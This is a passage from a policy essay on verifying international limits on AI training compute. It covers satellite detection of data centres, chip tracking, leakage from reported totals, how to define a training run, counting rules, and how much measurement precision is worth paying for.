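All of this helps only if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as limits get lower, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an agreement to fail. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. A site with about 5,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months.

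Their answer is to track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips and the memory they need. This is convincing for future chips but much less so for those already sold. They cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but located the sites of only 15 percent. Epoch AI was looking for large sites in public sources, and an intelligence agency could surely find more. Still, a government that hid a few thousand existing chips could ignore the trigger.

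### Instruments that show only the total

The CORRTEX recorder was one instrument of this kind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives another example, a detector that inspectors used under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to distinguish types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent physical measurement, because nobody can reliably detect a system's harmful effects before they happen.

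That is a good argument against a treaty that limits what models can do. It is weaker against a limit on computation, because chips, electricity and time are physical, and inspectors can count operations under an agreed rule without judging whether a model is dangerous.

A harder problem is that even a plain total can reveal sensitive information. Daley points out that a series of totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that data on chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can also store the figures and analyse them years later with better AI. If a country responds by releasing less data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

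Yes-or-no answers leak information too. If inspectors can keep asking whether a total is above a figure they choose, five answers can narrow any total between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to a range whose upper end is less than 1.3 times its lower end. An agreement should therefore fix the figure in advance and allow one question per model at each reporting date.

Daley also wants the inspected country to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but calls it conjecture whether this could work against a state. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They propose installing special-purpose devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run private checks. They think governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but expect that they could after a few years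 of serious effort. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could plant a hidden weakness in jointly built systems, so each side would want to examine the other's equipment first, as the 1990 protocol allowed.

Some information would still leak. The Soviet and American governments accepted that visitors would see the outside of a canister, and the parties to a compute agreement would similarly have to decide which minor secrets each was willing to reveal.

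### Where the comparison breaks down

A training run is easier to police than an explosion because it lasts longer. A cable team had a few milliseconds to take readings and could only protest an oversized test afterward. Inspectors of a training run can take readings for weeks and return with better instruments. They might also be able to stop the run before it exceeds the limit, if they act quickly. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a 90-day run would use 2 × 10²⁵ at a steady rate, it reaches the limit on day 45, so a check that takes 60 days is too late to prevent the breach. By the time the run ends, the developer may have copied the model.

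Defining where a run begins and ends is harder. Van der Vink and Paine note that the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. The 1990 protocol grouped weapon explosions by time and distance. Neither approach would work for training, because the parts of one run may be months and continents apart. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to spread a run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. The parts belong together because they contribute to the same parameters, so inspectors would have to trace those parameters from job to job.

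The counting rule matters even more. A treaty's wording doesn't affect how much energy an explosion releases, but a different counting rule can change a model's compute total several hundredfold. Two governments with perfect meters could still accuse each other of lying if they counted differently, so they would have to agree on what to count before they argued about accuracy.

### How much precision is worth buying

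MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer that uses 1.3 times the permitted compute gains about as much as it would by waiting three months for better methods. Using twice the permitted compute is equivalent to waiting about seven and a half months. Improving the measurement's accuracy from a factor of two to a factor of 1.3 therefore removes an advantage of less than five months. If methods improved faster, that advantage would be even smaller.

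Five months is a small correction to a limit that drifts by a factor of three every year, though it may matter a lot to two countries racing for a lasting lead. MIRI's full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that better development methods would weaken it. A government worried about capability would gain more by revising the limit regularly.

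Cheap, rough methods are good enough to detect large violations. A training run ten times over the limit would stand out even if the estimate of its compute were uncertain by a factor of two. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) caution in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that estimates from a site's energy use may reveal only large violations. Cost also matters because states are likely to be less willing to pay for checks on AI than on nuclear weapons as long as they treat AI security as a low priority, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

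A limited budget is probably best spent looking for undeclared chips first, and then removing any measurement bias between countries. Random errors of a factor of 1.4 would affect both sides equally and partly average out over many runs, but a bias of the same size in the readings from one country's chips would make that country look guilty year after year.
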